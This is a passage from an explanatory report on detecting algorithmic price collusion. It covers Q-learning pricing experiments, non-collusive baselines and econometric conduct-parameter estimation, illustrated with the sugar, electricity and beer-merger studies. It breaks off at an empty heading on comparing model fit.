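Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion broke down when programs were matched with new rivals, and that it did not recover as they continued to play. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the programs had adapted too closely to their training partners. When the programs could observe only their own past prices, collusion could survive rematching under some settings, because they had to learn simpler patterns that also worked with other rivals. Hiding the rival's price made high prices more durable in this case too.

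The collapse shows that high prices depended on the partner, but the lower prices that follow are not necessarily competitive. Suppose that after rematching in the 2020 market, one program charges 1.925 and its new partner charges 1.473. Their profits are 0.118 and 0.368, and the average Δ is only about 0.17. Yet neither program is responding well to the other's price. The first could nearly double its profit by charging 1.473, and the second could earn about 0.41 by charging 1.66. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found that two separately trained Q-learning programs that had stopped learning could even earn less than they would under competitive pricing. A baseline built from such pairs would be too low and would make ordinary competition look collusive.

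If the rematched programs continue learning, they have time to correct these mistakes, but also to coordinate again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that the rematched programs in the 2020 study did coordinate again after tens of thousands of further rounds. This conflicts with the finding by Eschenbaum and colleagues that collusion did not recover, and it means that a rematching baseline can depend on when the experimenter ends the run.

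### Separately trained programs that keep learning

Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted the 1,000 programs by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent that exploited it as fully as possible. They then treated the firms' choice of program and learning speed as a game, and looked for choices that neither firm would want to change. In this game, they never matched a program with its original partner, so that shared training would not affect the results. The rematched programs played for 10,000 rounds, a limit that might be realistic for a business, since it is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

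When both firms had a unit cost of 1, there was an equilibrium in which both chose programs that had colluded in training and let them adapt quickly. These pairs reached a Δ of about 0.70. In another equilibrium, the firms randomised among three options and reached about 0.50. Programs playing with their original partners could exceed 0.80 with little or no adaptation.

If an investigator used these separately trained programs as the baseline, most of the gap between static Nash and monopoly profits would count as non-collusive. Luo and colleagues, who measure from the static Nash outcome, instead describe the result as collusion arising from rational choices. The programs had ample opportunity to adapt to each other over 10,000 rounds. But Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs, so it is unclear whether coordination or limited learning kept profits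 high.

The equilibria also depended on the firms' costs. When one firm's cost fell to 0.8 and the other's remained at 1, collusion no longer persisted, because the lower-cost firm had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found a Δ of about 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each firm choose its own. Luo and colleagues also found less collusion when the programs started with lower estimates of future profits, which one can interpret as pessimism about whether the rival will cooperate.

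### Markets that mix programs and people

Replacing the partner program with a person has an even larger effect. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared Q-learning programs with people in the same market. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if its price was 4 or less. Sellers had no costs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner used 1 as the static Nash price, and the monopoly price was 4. The experiment had 313 participants, some of whom passively received a program's earnings. The programs that faced people had finished learning beforehand.

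| Sellers in the market | Average price, two firms | Average price, three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs, the rest people | 3.97 (no people) | 2.48 |
| Three programs | – | 2.26 |

With two firms, replacing one person with a program did not change prices by a statistically significant amount, but two programs came close to the monopoly price. With three firms, adding one program to two people appeared to lower prices, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.07). The program Werner selected for the human markets followed essentially the same rule in both market sizes. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4 or all had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. After sellers charged different prices, they therefore all had to charge 1 in the same round before the program would return to 4. That is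 probably harder with two people than with one, and very easy for two programs that follow the same rule.

Werner proposes human pricing as the counterfactual for algorithmic collusion. On that baseline, programs clearly raised prices in two-firm markets, where even experienced people averaged only 2.84. In three-firm markets, people averaged 2.40 by their third and last game, and the programs' 2.26 was not significantly different. That 2.26 is still well above the static Nash price of 1, so whether it counts as supra-competitive depends on the baseline. These human prices may already include tacit collusion, as may the prices managers set before adopting software.

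Even the static Nash price is debatable here. With two firms, a common price of 2 is an equilibrium as well as a common price of 1, because undercutting from 2 to 1 doubles a seller's customers but halves its price. In their first game, pairs of people averaged 2.14, which is 38 percent of the way from 1 to the monopoly price but only 7 percent of the way from 2.

### What a rerun can identify

Rerunning the agents estimates the distribution of outcomes for one set of algorithms, settings and partners in one model of the market. Changing any of these can change the distribution greatly. Werner ran 10 million simulations for each market size, covering a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In three-firm markets, 53 percent of the strategies learned across the whole range always charged the Nash price, compared with 1 percent at the settings Werner chose for the main comparison.

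Suppose both sellers in Wu and Zeevi's market charge 2.00 for a long time. If they ignored each other's prices and reduced their exploration at the same rate, that price is an ordinary result of independent learning, since most such runs ended above the Nash price. If one seller reduced its exploration much more slowly than the other, a lasting price of 2.00 would suggest that something else was keeping prices up, because average prices in those simulations clustered around 1.5625 and none were near-collusive. More reruns would measure each price distribution more precisely, but they could not show which exploration rates the firms would have chosen independently.

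Investigators could check the firms' code and logs for the settings they used. But if the firms had agreed on those settings, rerunning the programs with them would produce a baseline that includes the effect of the agreement, and the conduct under investigation would look uncoordinated. Such agreements are a realistic concern. Eschenbaum and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on firms coordinating the design of their algorithms, and Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that agreeing on settings, or using the same pretrained algorithm, can already be an illegal anti-competitive practice.

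To avoid the problem, an investigator would have to draw each firm's settings separately, from those the firm might plausibly have chosen alone. Luo and colleagues' game offers one way to do this, because it predicts what profit-seeking firms would choose. But its main Q-learning version gives firms only ten combinations of program and learning speed, and a different set could change the predicted prices. Deterministic programs such as UCB are even harder to handle. With fixed settings and noiseless demand, every rerun gives the same result, but a slightly different exploration bonus can give the opposite one.

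## How do economists infer competition from prices when costs are hidden?

An investigator who cannot rerun the sellers' programs may still have records of prices and sales. Since about 1980, economists have used such records to separate the effects of costs and competition by studying how prices respond to changes in demand. They estimate the strength of competition as a number, alongside costs and demand.

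### From one firm's decision to the conduct parameter

Suppose N identical firms sell the same product. The market price P(Q) depends on their total output Q, and its slope P′(Q) is negative because buyers take more only at a lower price. A firm that makes q units and adds one more earns the price P on it, but the extra output lowers the price of all its other units. A profit-maximising firm expands until the net gain equals its marginal cost MC, the cost of one more unit:

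P + (1 + v)·P′(Q)·q = MC

Here v is the firm's belief about how much its rivals' combined output will change if it makes one more unit. Economists call this belief a conjectural variation. Since each firm makes Q/N units, we can replace q with Q/N and write θ for (1 + v)/N. This gives the supply relation:

P = MC(Q) − θ·P′(Q)·Q

The number θ is the conduct parameter. A firm that expects its rivals to cut output by as much as it adds (v = −1) expects no effect on the price, so θ is 0 and the price equals marginal cost. If the firm expects no reaction (v = 0), θ is 1/N, as in Cournot competition, the one-round equilibrium when firms choose quantities. If it expects every rival to match its increase (v = N − 1), θ is 1 and the price is the monopoly price. The parameter also equals the markup as a share of price, multiplied by the price elasticity of demand. If the markup is 20 percent of the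 price and a 1 percent price increase reduces the market's sales by 2 percent, θ is 0.4.

The scale from 0 to 1 does not specify a non-collusive baseline. In a market with two firms, the static Nash value of θ is 0.5 if the firms choose quantities and 0 if they choose prices, so an estimate of 0.5 would look collusive only in the second case.

*The estimation of the degree of oligopoly power* (1982) presented an early framework for estimating conjectural variations, which are a firm's beliefs about how its rivals would react to its choices. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2026) notes that these beliefs need not match how rivals would react. Models that require a match may have several equilibria or none. Some economists therefore treat the conduct parameter θ only as a summary of the gap between price and marginal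 cost. This interpretation suits Q-learning programs, which hold no beliefs about their rivals.

### Why the same prices fit competition and monopoly

Let demand be P = A − bQ and marginal cost be c + dQ. The supply relation is then P = c + (d + θb)Q. When A changes, price and output move along this line, so economists can estimate its slope, d + θb, but not how much of it comes from costs (d) and how much from conduct (θb).

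Suppose A = 12, b = 1, c = 2, and the measured slope is 1. Then the price is 7 and output is 5. Three explanations fit these values equally well, and all three predict a price of 9 if A rises to 16. But they predict different prices for the case where firms take the price as given.

| Explanation | Price if firms were price takers | Slope of the supply relation if b = 2 | Price after demand rotates to 17 − 2Q |
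|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, θ = 0 | 7.00 | 1 | 7.00 |
| d = 0.5, θ = 0.5 | 5.33 | 1.5 | 8.43 |
| d = 0, θ = 1 | 2.00 | 2 | 9.50 |

The observed price of 7 could therefore be equal to the competitive price, 31 percent above it, or three and a half times as high, depending on a cost curve that the investigator cannot see.

*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) provides the solution in the last two columns. The new demand curve is steeper but still passes through the old price and output. Price takers have no reason to change anything, because they respond only to the price. A monopolist raises its price because it now loses fewer sales by doing so. To rotate demand, an investigator needs something that changes how sensitive buyers are to price, and Bresnahan suggested the price of a substitute product.

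An investigator who knows that marginal cost does not vary with output does not need the rotation, because d is then 0, and a slope of 1 with b = 1 means θ is 1. The investigator can also assume a value for θ and estimate costs instead. Aryal and Zincenko (2023), in *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information*, did this for 20 oil-producing countries by assuming that they competed in quantities. If those countries had been coordinating, some of the effect of coordination would have appeared in the estimates as higher costs.

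### Which changes in demand are enough

Rotation works even when the shape of the cost curve is unknown, provided the investigator observes two demand conditions that lead to the same output. Marginal cost is then the same in both, as long as input costs have not changed. Setting the two supply relations equal gives

θ = (P₁ − P₂) ÷ ((b₁ − b₂)·Q)

If b rises from 1 to 2 while output stays at 5 and the price rises from 7 to 9.50, θ is 0.5 whatever the cost curve looks like.

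Lau (1982), in *On identifying the degree of competitiveness from industry price and output data*, tried to establish exactly when demand allows such an inference. According to Lau's theorem, with one exception, price and output data fail to identify θ if and only if demand has the form P(Q, r(X)), where a single index r combines all outside influences X, such as income and weather. At given costs, each value of the index normally leads to a different output. Two observations with the same output therefore have the same demand curve, so they provide no difference in demand from which to infer θ.

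The exception is P = Q^(−1/θ)·r(X) + s(Q), where s is any function of output. Under the true θ, a change in r shifts P and θ·P′(Q)·Q by equal and opposite amounts, so the firm's output stays the same. Output would change under any other value of θ.

Matsumura and Otani (2026) show that Lau's theorem, which economists long treated as the general version of Bresnahan's result, is wrong. One of their counterexamples uses the demand function P = Q + r(1 − Q), with r above 1. At an output of 0.5, a monopolist's marginal revenue is 1 for every r. If marginal cost there is also 1, the monopolist keeps producing 0.5 while the price changes with r. Price takers with the same cost curve at every r could not behave that way. The data therefore rule out competition, even though demand depends on a single index and does not have Lau's exceptional form. Matsumura and Otani trace the error to a step in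 which Lau converts one cost function into another and overlooks that the conversion depends on demand.

They propose that θ is unidentified if and only if demand has the form P = Q^α·r(X) + s(Q), where α is not −1/θ. They interpret this to mean that outside influences change only the intercept of demand or only its slope, and so cannot rotate it. The condition seems to miss some cases where demand depends on a single index. If every change in the index changes output at given input costs, the investigator never sees two demand curves at the same output. Another value of θ will then fit the data with some other cost curve, unless the investigator assumes a particular shape for the curve, such as a straight line. An estimate is safer if it uses two variables that affect demand in different ways.

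### Can the linear model be estimated?

Even an identified parameter can be hard to estimate from a real sample. In *Collinearity in Linear Structural Models of Market Power*, Perloff and Shen (2012) argued that the linear model cannot be estimated at all if its equations hold exactly.

The problem is easiest to see when only b changes. The investigator regresses the price on Q and bQ. Equating demand and supply gives (1 + θ)bQ + dQ = A − c, so if A and c are constant, bQ and Q lie on an exact straight line and no regression can separate their effects. Random noise makes the calculation possible but leaves the estimates unstable. In the working-paper version, Perloff and Shen (2001) simulated 1,000 data sets of 50 observations each, with a true θ of 0.5. The average estimate was −0.31 with almost no noise and −1.53 with the most noise.

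Matsumura and Otani (2023), in *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, found a mistake in Perloff and Shen's proof. The proof showed that a set of variables was collinear, but the set included a demand shifter, a variable that moves A and does not appear in the supply relation. Without the shifter, the remaining variables are not collinear as long as the shifter affects demand and varies separately from them. The simulations did not meet the first condition because they set the shifter's effect on demand to zero.

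When Matsumura and Otani restored the demand shifter, the typical error in θ under moderate noise was 0.35 with 50 observations and 0.06 with 1,000. With four times as much noise, 50 observations were useless, but 1,000 reduced the typical error to about 0.25. Without the shifter, they reproduced the original failure, and the average estimate was still −0.18 after 1,000 observations with almost no noise. These results support Bresnahan's method, but they also mean Perloff and Shen's warning applies to any market where the investigator can find a variable that rotates demand but none that shifts it independently.

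In a log-linear version of the model, which uses the logarithms of price and output, researchers had reported estimates of θ that were implausibly low or negative. Matsumura and Otani (2024), in *Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets with Equilibrium Existence and Uniqueness Conditions*, found that the estimation software was searching among parameter values for which no equilibrium price exists. Excluding those values brought the estimates back between 0 and 1. Even so, with a true θ of 0.5 and 1,500 simulated markets, the typical error was 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.29 expected from drawing a number at random between 0 and 1. A modified procedure reduced the error to 0.22. The rotation of demand in these simulations was weak, changing the slope by at most 10 percent.

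The test can also fail to detect imperfect competition when the rotation is strong. *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data* (Matsumura and Otani, 2023) simulated markets with five Cournot competitors, so the true θ was 0.2. With 1,000 markets, the test rejected perfect competition less than 80 percent of the time, however strong the rotation. A failure to reject θ = 0 is therefore weak evidence that firms are competing.

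Halving the difference in θ between collusion and the non-collusive baseline quadruples the number of markets needed to detect the collusion, assuming equally noisy estimates. If the baseline is five-firm Cournot competition (θ = 0.2), detecting partial collusion at θ = 0.3 takes about 64 times as many markets as detecting a full cartel at θ = 1.

### Profit weights for differentiated products

When products differ, as in the market of Calvano and colleagues, there is no single price or total output to put into the supply relation. Economists instead assume that each firm maximises its own profit plus κ times its rival's profit. Unlike θ, the profit weight κ is always 0 at the static Nash baseline, where firms price independently. It is 1 when they maximise joint profit. If N identical firms choose quantities and each puts a weight of κ on every rival's profit, then θ equals (1 + (N − 1)κ)/N.

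In the 2020 market, if both firms have unit cost c and sales s, their common price is

p = c + μ/(1 − (1 + κ)s)

Setting κ to 0 or 1 gives the formulas for the static Nash and monopoly prices, respectively. A price of 1.70 in this market is consistent with a unit cost of 1 and a κ of about 0.48, or with a unit cost of about 1.26 and a κ of 0.

A change in demand can again distinguish the explanations. Suppose both products improve, so that a rises from 2 to 2.5, and costs stay the same. High-cost firms that price independently would raise their price from 1.70 to about 1.75, while low-cost firms that partly coordinate would raise theirs from the same 1.70 to about 1.87. The comparison depends on knowing the demand formula and on the improvement leaving costs unchanged.

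Markets with differentiated products offer more changes of this kind. A firm that sells several products considers that cutting the price of one takes sales from the others. If two firms collude, each should treat the other's products a little like its own. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) applies this idea by building one set of variables from the products each firm owns and another from the suspected colluders' combined products.

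| Estimate | Records needed | Outside changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| θ, with marginal cost known | Price, total output and marginal cost | A change in input costs, to trace out demand |
| θ, with marginal cost unknown | Price and total output in many markets or periods | The same, plus variables that shift and rotate demand |
| κ, with marginal cost unknown | Price and sales of each product, its features and its owner | A change in input costs, plus a change in products or ownership that alters markups but not the firm's own costs |

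The American brewers Miller and Coors combined their US operations in 2008, and the prices of both MillerCoors and its main rival, Anheuser-Busch, rose soon afterwards. Miller and Weinberg (2016), in *The Market Power Effects of a Merger*, studied supermarket sales in 39 regions from 2001 to 2011, along with household incomes and the cost of trucking beer to each region. They estimated that, after the merger, each of the two companies acted as if it put a weight of 0.26 on the other's profit. The published version, *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (Miller and Weinberg, 2017), estimates that prices were 6 to 8 percent higher than they would have been under independent pricing.

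Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise by 13 percent to explain the same prices without coordination, and public company documents gave no sign of such a rise. For their estimate, Miller and Weinberg assume that Anheuser-Busch's unobserved costs and demand changed no differently from those of two importers, Modelo and Heineken. They acknowledge that the recession, which began around the same time, might have helped the brewers coordinate.

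The model allows for coordination only after the merger, so it assumes that the brewers priced independently before it. If they had already been coordinating, the non-collusive baseline would be wrong. *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers* (2025) addresses this problem for airlines. Separating coordination from the merged firm's own incentive to raise prices requires knowing the level of conduct before the merger as well as how much it changed afterward. Business and leisure passengers can be used to estimate that earlier level because they respond differently to fares. Comparing the two groups provides the change in demand slope needed to separate conduct from cost.

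## When does the conduct parameter give the wrong answer?

Estimating the conduct parameter θ requires assuming that markups rise in proportion to output. If demand is linear with slope b, the supply relation sets the markup at θbQ, so 20 percent more output must come with a 20 percent higher markup. Firms in a one-round equilibrium and perfect cartels both behave this way, but firms that keep prices up by threatening each other may not. *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (Corts, 1999) showed with algebra and simulations that the method can then severely misjudge market power.

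### A markup that does not move

With reliable cost records, an investigator could calculate θ from a single period:

θ = (P − MC) ÷ (bQ)

Without them, the investigator has to wait for demand to change and use the change in the markup:

estimated θ = change in (P − MC) ÷ (b × change in Q)

If marginal cost is constant, the markup changes by the same amount as the price, which the investigator can see. The first formula measures how large the markup is, and the second measures how fast it grows with output. *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models* (Kim and Knittel, 2004) explains that the two agree only if the markup's increase with each extra unit of output equals the markup divided by output.

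Suppose b is 1 and colluders with a constant unit cost of 10 sell 10 units at a price of 15. Their markup is 5, so θ is 0.5. If demand then rises and they sell 12 units, the estimate depends only on how the markup changes.

| Markup at Q = 12 | True θ at Q = 12 | Estimated θ | Estimated unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 1 | 5 |

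If the markup stays at 5, the estimated cost includes all of it, and the colluders look like price takers with a unit cost of 15. More data from the same firms would not correct this error, and would make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer.

### Why colluders' markups may not follow demand

Kim and Knittel use a 1986 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner to explain why a markup might fall when demand rises. Colluders have to keep the price low enough that no firm gains by undercutting. In a boom, undercutting wins more sales, but the punishment that follows costs the firm no more than usual if future demand does not depend on today's.

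Suppose two firms sell an identical product at a unit cost of 10. In each round, demand is either P = 25 − Q or P = 27 − Q, with equal probability, and if either firm undercuts, both price at cost forever after. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market for one round, so it gains half of that round's total profit but loses half of the average round's total profit in every later round. If firms value next round's profit at half of this round's, those later losses add up to half of one average round's profit. Collusion therefore survives a high-demand round only if the firms earn no more in that round than they do on average.

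When demand is low, the firms can charge the monopoly price of 17.50, sell 7.5 units and earn 56.25 in total. In a boom, the monopoly price of 18.50 would yield 72.25, but the firms would be too tempted to undercut it. The most profitable price they can sustain in a boom is 14.50, at which they sell 12.5 units and again earn 56.25. The true θ is 1 when demand is low and 0.36 in a boom, but the estimated θ is −0.6 because the markup falls by 3, from 7.50 to 4.50, while sales rise by 5 units.

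A small change in the firms' patience removes the error. If they value next round's profit at 53 percent of this round's, they can charge the monopoly price in both states, and the estimate is correctly 1. If they value it at less than 50 percent, they cannot collude at all, and the estimate is correctly 0. The method fails between these values, where the firms can collude but cannot sustain the monopoly price in both states.

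### Tests against measured costs

A few industries have cost records good enough to check the method. In *Testing static oligopoly models*, Genesove and Mullin (1998) studied American sugar refining from 1890 to 1914. Refiners needed 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make each pound of refined sugar, and their other variable costs were about 26 cents per 100 pounds, according to testimony and government audits. Fruit canning made buyers less sensitive to price every summer, which rotated the demand curve as the method requires.

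Using the cost records, Genesove and Mullin calculated a θ of about 0.10. Without the records, they estimated 0.038, with a standard error of 0.024, so they could reject monopoly but not perfect competition. They also estimated other variable costs at 47 cents instead of 26, which meant that much of the markup was counted as cost.

The estimate was low because prices hardly responded to the canning season. According to the estimated demand curve, a monopolist would have charged about $1.05 more per 100 pounds in summer, but actual prices rose by only about 8 cents. Measured θ fell from 0.16 in the second quarter to 0.08 in the third. Conduct changed with the season used to measure it, which is how Genesove and Mullin restate Corts's objection. Refiners may have been reluctant to start a price war just before their best months, but the pattern could also come from treating only the third quarter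 as the canning season.

A markup can also be unresponsive to demand for reasons other than collusion. Henry Havemeyer, who ran the dominant refiner, acknowledged setting the price in 1888 and 1894 to keep out refined sugar from Europe. A price held just low enough to keep imports out does not rise with domestic demand, so the estimated θ would be near 0 however large the markup was.

The method did much better at measuring changes in conduct. During two price wars, θ measured from cost records was 0.127 lower than in normal times, and estimated θ was 0.112 lower. Both also fell by about 0.18 as the dominant refiner's share of capacity dropped from 90 to 60 percent. But Genesove and Mullin caution that sugar was extraordinarily well suited to the method. True θ was also low, and Corts had argued that the method performs poorly only when θ is large.

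Two suppliers dominated Britain's electricity market after deregulation. Wolfram (1999), in *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market*, estimated markups with and without cost data. All the estimates put prices above marginal cost but well below what most models of two-firm competition predict. Wolfram suggests that regulation, the threat of entry and financial contracts may explain this. A model tested by Crawford (2007) predicts markups of 22 to 23 percent in bids at peak demand, very close to Wolfram's estimates. However, Kim and Knittel report that Wolfram's conduct-parameter estimate was too noisy to rule out either perfect competition or the markup calculated from costs.

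Kim and Knittel ran the same kind of check on California's wholesale electricity market from 1998 to 2000. They calculated marginal cost from fuel prices and the known efficiency of each power plant, then estimated θ without using those data.

| Market and assumed demand | θ from cost data | θ estimated without cost data | Did the estimate track changes in conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, linear | 0.107 | 0.038 | Yes |
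| California, linear | 0.070 | 0.063 | No |
| California, linear-log | About 0.07 | 0.162 | No |
| California, log-log | About 0.07 | 0.226 | No |

An investigator without cost data would not have known to choose the linear version, which appears to have worked. The log-log estimate of 0.226 is about what five equal firms competing in quantities would produce (θ = 0.2), and California had roughly five large suppliers of similar size. An investigator using the log-log estimate would have concluded that the suppliers were at their static Nash baseline, when they were pricing well below it.

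The estimates for California also got the changes in θ wrong. Measured θ was much the same in all three years, but the estimates showed a significant increase in 2000. Measured θ was highest at peak hours on weekdays, at 0.092, whereas all three versions of the estimates showed the highest market power at weekends. Supplying the true effect of some input costs generally did not help.

These errors go in both directions. Corts's analysis mostly predicts underestimates for imperfect collusion, as in sugar, but Kim and Knittel cite Karen Clay and Werner Troesken's study of the nineteenth-century whiskey industry, in which every version overstated the markup. An investigator therefore cannot correct an estimate by adding a standard amount.

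### Puller's correction

Puller (2009), in *Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding*, proposed a correction that requires data on each firm's output. When colluders hold the price below the monopoly level to prevent undercutting, an extra term enters the supply relation. This term causes the bias because it varies with demand. In Puller's model, the term is the same for every colluding firm in a given period, so giving each period its own constant in the regression removes it. The investigator then estimates conduct from how margins differ between firms that produce different amounts in the same period.

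The repair assumes that firms know current demand and collude as profitably as the threat of undercutting allows. Puller derives it for identical firms, but the method needs firms that differ, because identical firms would produce equal amounts and it learns from differences within a period. Puller argues that one constant per period would still be enough when firms differ, but does not model how unequal firms would divide the market.

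Learning agents need not collude as profitably as possible. In the market simulated by Calvano and colleagues, a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if firms value next round's profit at least about 39 percent as much as this round's. The pricing programs valued it at 95 percent but still rarely reached the monopoly price. Something other than the temptation to undercut kept prices below that level, and its effect may have differed across firms and periods.

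Fan and Sullivan (2019) instead built the repeated game into the model they estimated. They found only one example in which their model was equivalent to the conduct-parameter model, and that example required identical products, symmetric firms and linear demand.

### When programs set the prices

Pricing programs can produce Corts's constant markup without any threat of punishment. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues choose a price by looking up the previous round's prices in a table that doesn't include demand. Once two such programs have settled on a price, they keep charging it when demand changes, unless the change lasts long enough for them to relearn. They learn slowly, so ordinary fluctuations in demand might not affect their prices.

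Suppose both programs charge 1.70 and the quality of both products, a, rises from 2 to 2.5. Each firm's sales increase from 0.435 to 0.490 and the price stays the same. The only profit weight κ that fits both observations is −1, with a unit cost of 1.45. Taken literally, this estimate means that each firm values a loss to its rival as much as an equal gain to itself. The estimate would also be −1 if the programs had settled at the static Nash price of 1.473 or the monopoly price of 1.925, so it can't be used to tell how high prices are. This problem would not arise with software that uses current demand as an input.

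Programs that are still learning create a different error. Suppose a market grows from 10 units to 12 over two years while the sellers' programs raise their markup from 3 to 5. With b = 1, the true θ rises from 0.30 to 0.42. A regression that assumes constant conduct attributes the whole markup increase to demand and estimates θ as 1. Genesove and Mullin point out that θ may vary as long as its variation is unrelated to the demand changes used to estimate it. That condition is hard to defend when learning and market growth happen together.

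Prices set during exploration are also not chosen to maximise profit. The 15 permitted prices in the 2020 market average 1.70, so the average price of two programs choosing at random would suggest a κ of roughly 0.5. If the software records which prices were random, an investigator can exclude them when estimating conduct. The investigator can also use them to estimate demand, because random price changes are unrelated to anything else that affects buyers. The Californian results show how useful a reliable demand curve would be.

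### Collusive estimates from correlated experiments

Even a correct estimate of κ may not indicate coordination. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) analyses sellers that each keep a main price for a batch of periods and vary it slightly to learn about demand. At the end of the batch, each seller fits a straight line relating its sales to its own price and any rivals' prices it can see, calculates the price that would maximise its revenue, and moves its main price part of the way there.

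The sellers never communicate, but their experiments may happen at the same time. Light and Wang suggest several reasons, such as marketplaces limiting how often sellers can update prices, or repricing software updating many clients on one schedule. If a rival's unseen price tends to rise at the same time as a seller's own, the seller underestimates how sensitive buyers are to its price.

Light and Wang prove that, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium. Each seller ends up acting as if raising its own price by 1 would make a rival's price change by A. When sellers see only their own prices and sales,

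A = Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ÷ Var(Zᵢ)

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the two sellers' experimental price changes. The conjectural variation here comes from a statistical error by programs that need not know they have rivals.

In Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market, A plays the same role as the chance relationship r between the sellers' past prices, except that a schedule can determine A. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* points out that Light and Wang assume that the correlation between experiments converges.

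| Timing of the two sellers' experiments | A | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.5625 (static Nash) |
| Each tries its higher price half the time, and they match in 75 percent of periods | 0.5 | 1.79 |
| Always the same | 1 | 2.083 (collusive) |

The convergence result applies to all three rows because each seller's own price affects its sales strongly enough compared with its rival's price. If both sellers could see and account for each other's prices, the long-run price would be 1.5625 even with correlated timing, as long as the timing was not identical. With identical timing, the two prices would always move together, so neither seller could separate their effects on its sales.

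In this market, an investigator who knew the demand formula and the sellers' costs would estimate a κ equal to A. Two sellers with identical timing would appear to be maximising joint profit. Changes in demand would not reveal the mistake, because once the programs had relearned, they would set the same price as a joint monopolist. The estimate is free of Corts's bias and describes the markup correctly, but it would mislead an investigator who interpreted it as evidence of coordination.

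A change in one seller's costs could distinguish coordination from misjudged demand. Suppose both sellers have no costs and charge 2.083, and the second seller's unit cost then rises by 0.50. A joint monopolist would leave the first price at 2.083 and raise the second to 2.333. Light and Wang's model does not include costs, but if its sellers subtracted them when choosing prices, the first price would rise to 2.133 and the second to 2.283. The results differ because coordinating firms take each other's margins into account, while these learners only misjudge their own demand. But each price differs by only 0.05 between the two cases, which would be difficult to detect in noisy data.

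Correlated experiments can also push prices below the static Nash level. Light and Wang describe small sellers that all track one large seller but not each other. Even if all sellers' experiments are positively correlated, the small sellers' experiments can be negatively related once each has accounted for the large seller's price. The small sellers then overestimate how sensitive buyers are to price and charge too little. If they began to collude and prices rose only to the static Nash level, an investigator using that level as the non-collusive baseline would miss the collusion.

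Whether the baseline should include the common schedule is a separate choice. Light and Wang take the timing of experiments as given, and note that a platform or software provider that deliberately used this timing to influence prices would raise separate legal questions.

### What records from the software can fix

The Corts critique matters less if investigators can obtain the costs that a pricing program uses. They can then calculate θ or κ from the markup instead of inferring it from changes in demand. They still need a demand curve, but the result seems less sensitive to its form. In California, θ calculated from cost data stayed between 0.070 and 0.073 across three forms of demand, while the estimates without cost data ranged from 0.063 to 0.226. In sugar, θ calculated from cost data was close to 0.10 under each of four forms of demand.

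Even an accurately recorded cost may differ from the cost that matters for pricing. In 45 percent of hours in California, the market price was below the marginal cost calculated from engineering data. Kim and Knittel attribute this mainly to the expense of shutting plants down and restarting them, which the data left out. In those hours, they lowered the calculated cost to match the price. The same problem could arise if a retailer's program recorded an item's wholesale price but not the value of keeping scarce stock for later customers.

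The false positives that Light and Wang identify are a greater problem for algorithms, because investigators cannot tell from cost records why a markup is high. They might be able to tell from logs of price experiments. If two sellers charged 2.083 in Wu and Zeevi's market and their logs showed independent experiments, correlated timing could not explain the price. If A was close to 1, these programs would reach that price without responding to each other, and the investigator would have to find out who set the schedule.

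## What do conduct tests and adoption studies show about deployed pricing software?

An investigator can write down two specific models of how firms set prices and check which one fits the records better, instead of estimating a conduct parameter. Economists have run such tests on software that American landlords use to set rents. Others have compared prices at firms that adopted pricing software with prices at firms that did not. Both kinds of study have found higher prices where competitors use software, but neither has yet ruled out the possibility that the programs learn independently and overprice by mistake.

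### How data can prove a model wrong

Any model of conduct implies a markup. Subtracting that markup from the observed price gives the cost the firm must have had if the model is true. In 2014, Steven Berry and Philip Haile showed how to use these implied costs to test a model. The investigator needs an instrument, a variable that changes markups but is unrelated to the unobserved part of costs. If implied costs rise or fall with the instrument, the model is wrong.

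Suppose that in the market of Calvano and colleagues, two firms each have a unit cost of 1 and charge 1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit. Buyers' alternative to both products then gets worse (a₀ falls from 0 to −0.5), and the firms raise their price to about 2.312. Under joint-profit maximisation, these prices imply a cost of 1 both before and after the change, but under independent pricing they imply that the cost rose from 1.53 to 1.89. A change in buyers' alternative should not affect the firms' costs, so the investigator can reject independent pricing.

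An instrument has to change at least one firm's marginal revenue, the extra revenue from selling one more unit. Bresnahan's rotation of demand does this. A change in a rival's costs, the number or features of competing products, or the kinds of people buying can also do it.

Even a valid instrument may not distinguish between two models of firm conduct. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of firms that always add a fixed percentage to cost. Their markups change only when their costs do, so no valid instrument can distinguish a rule of adding 50 percent from a rule of adding 200 percent. The test would therefore fail on software that simply applies a cost-plus rule.

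### Comparing the fit of two models

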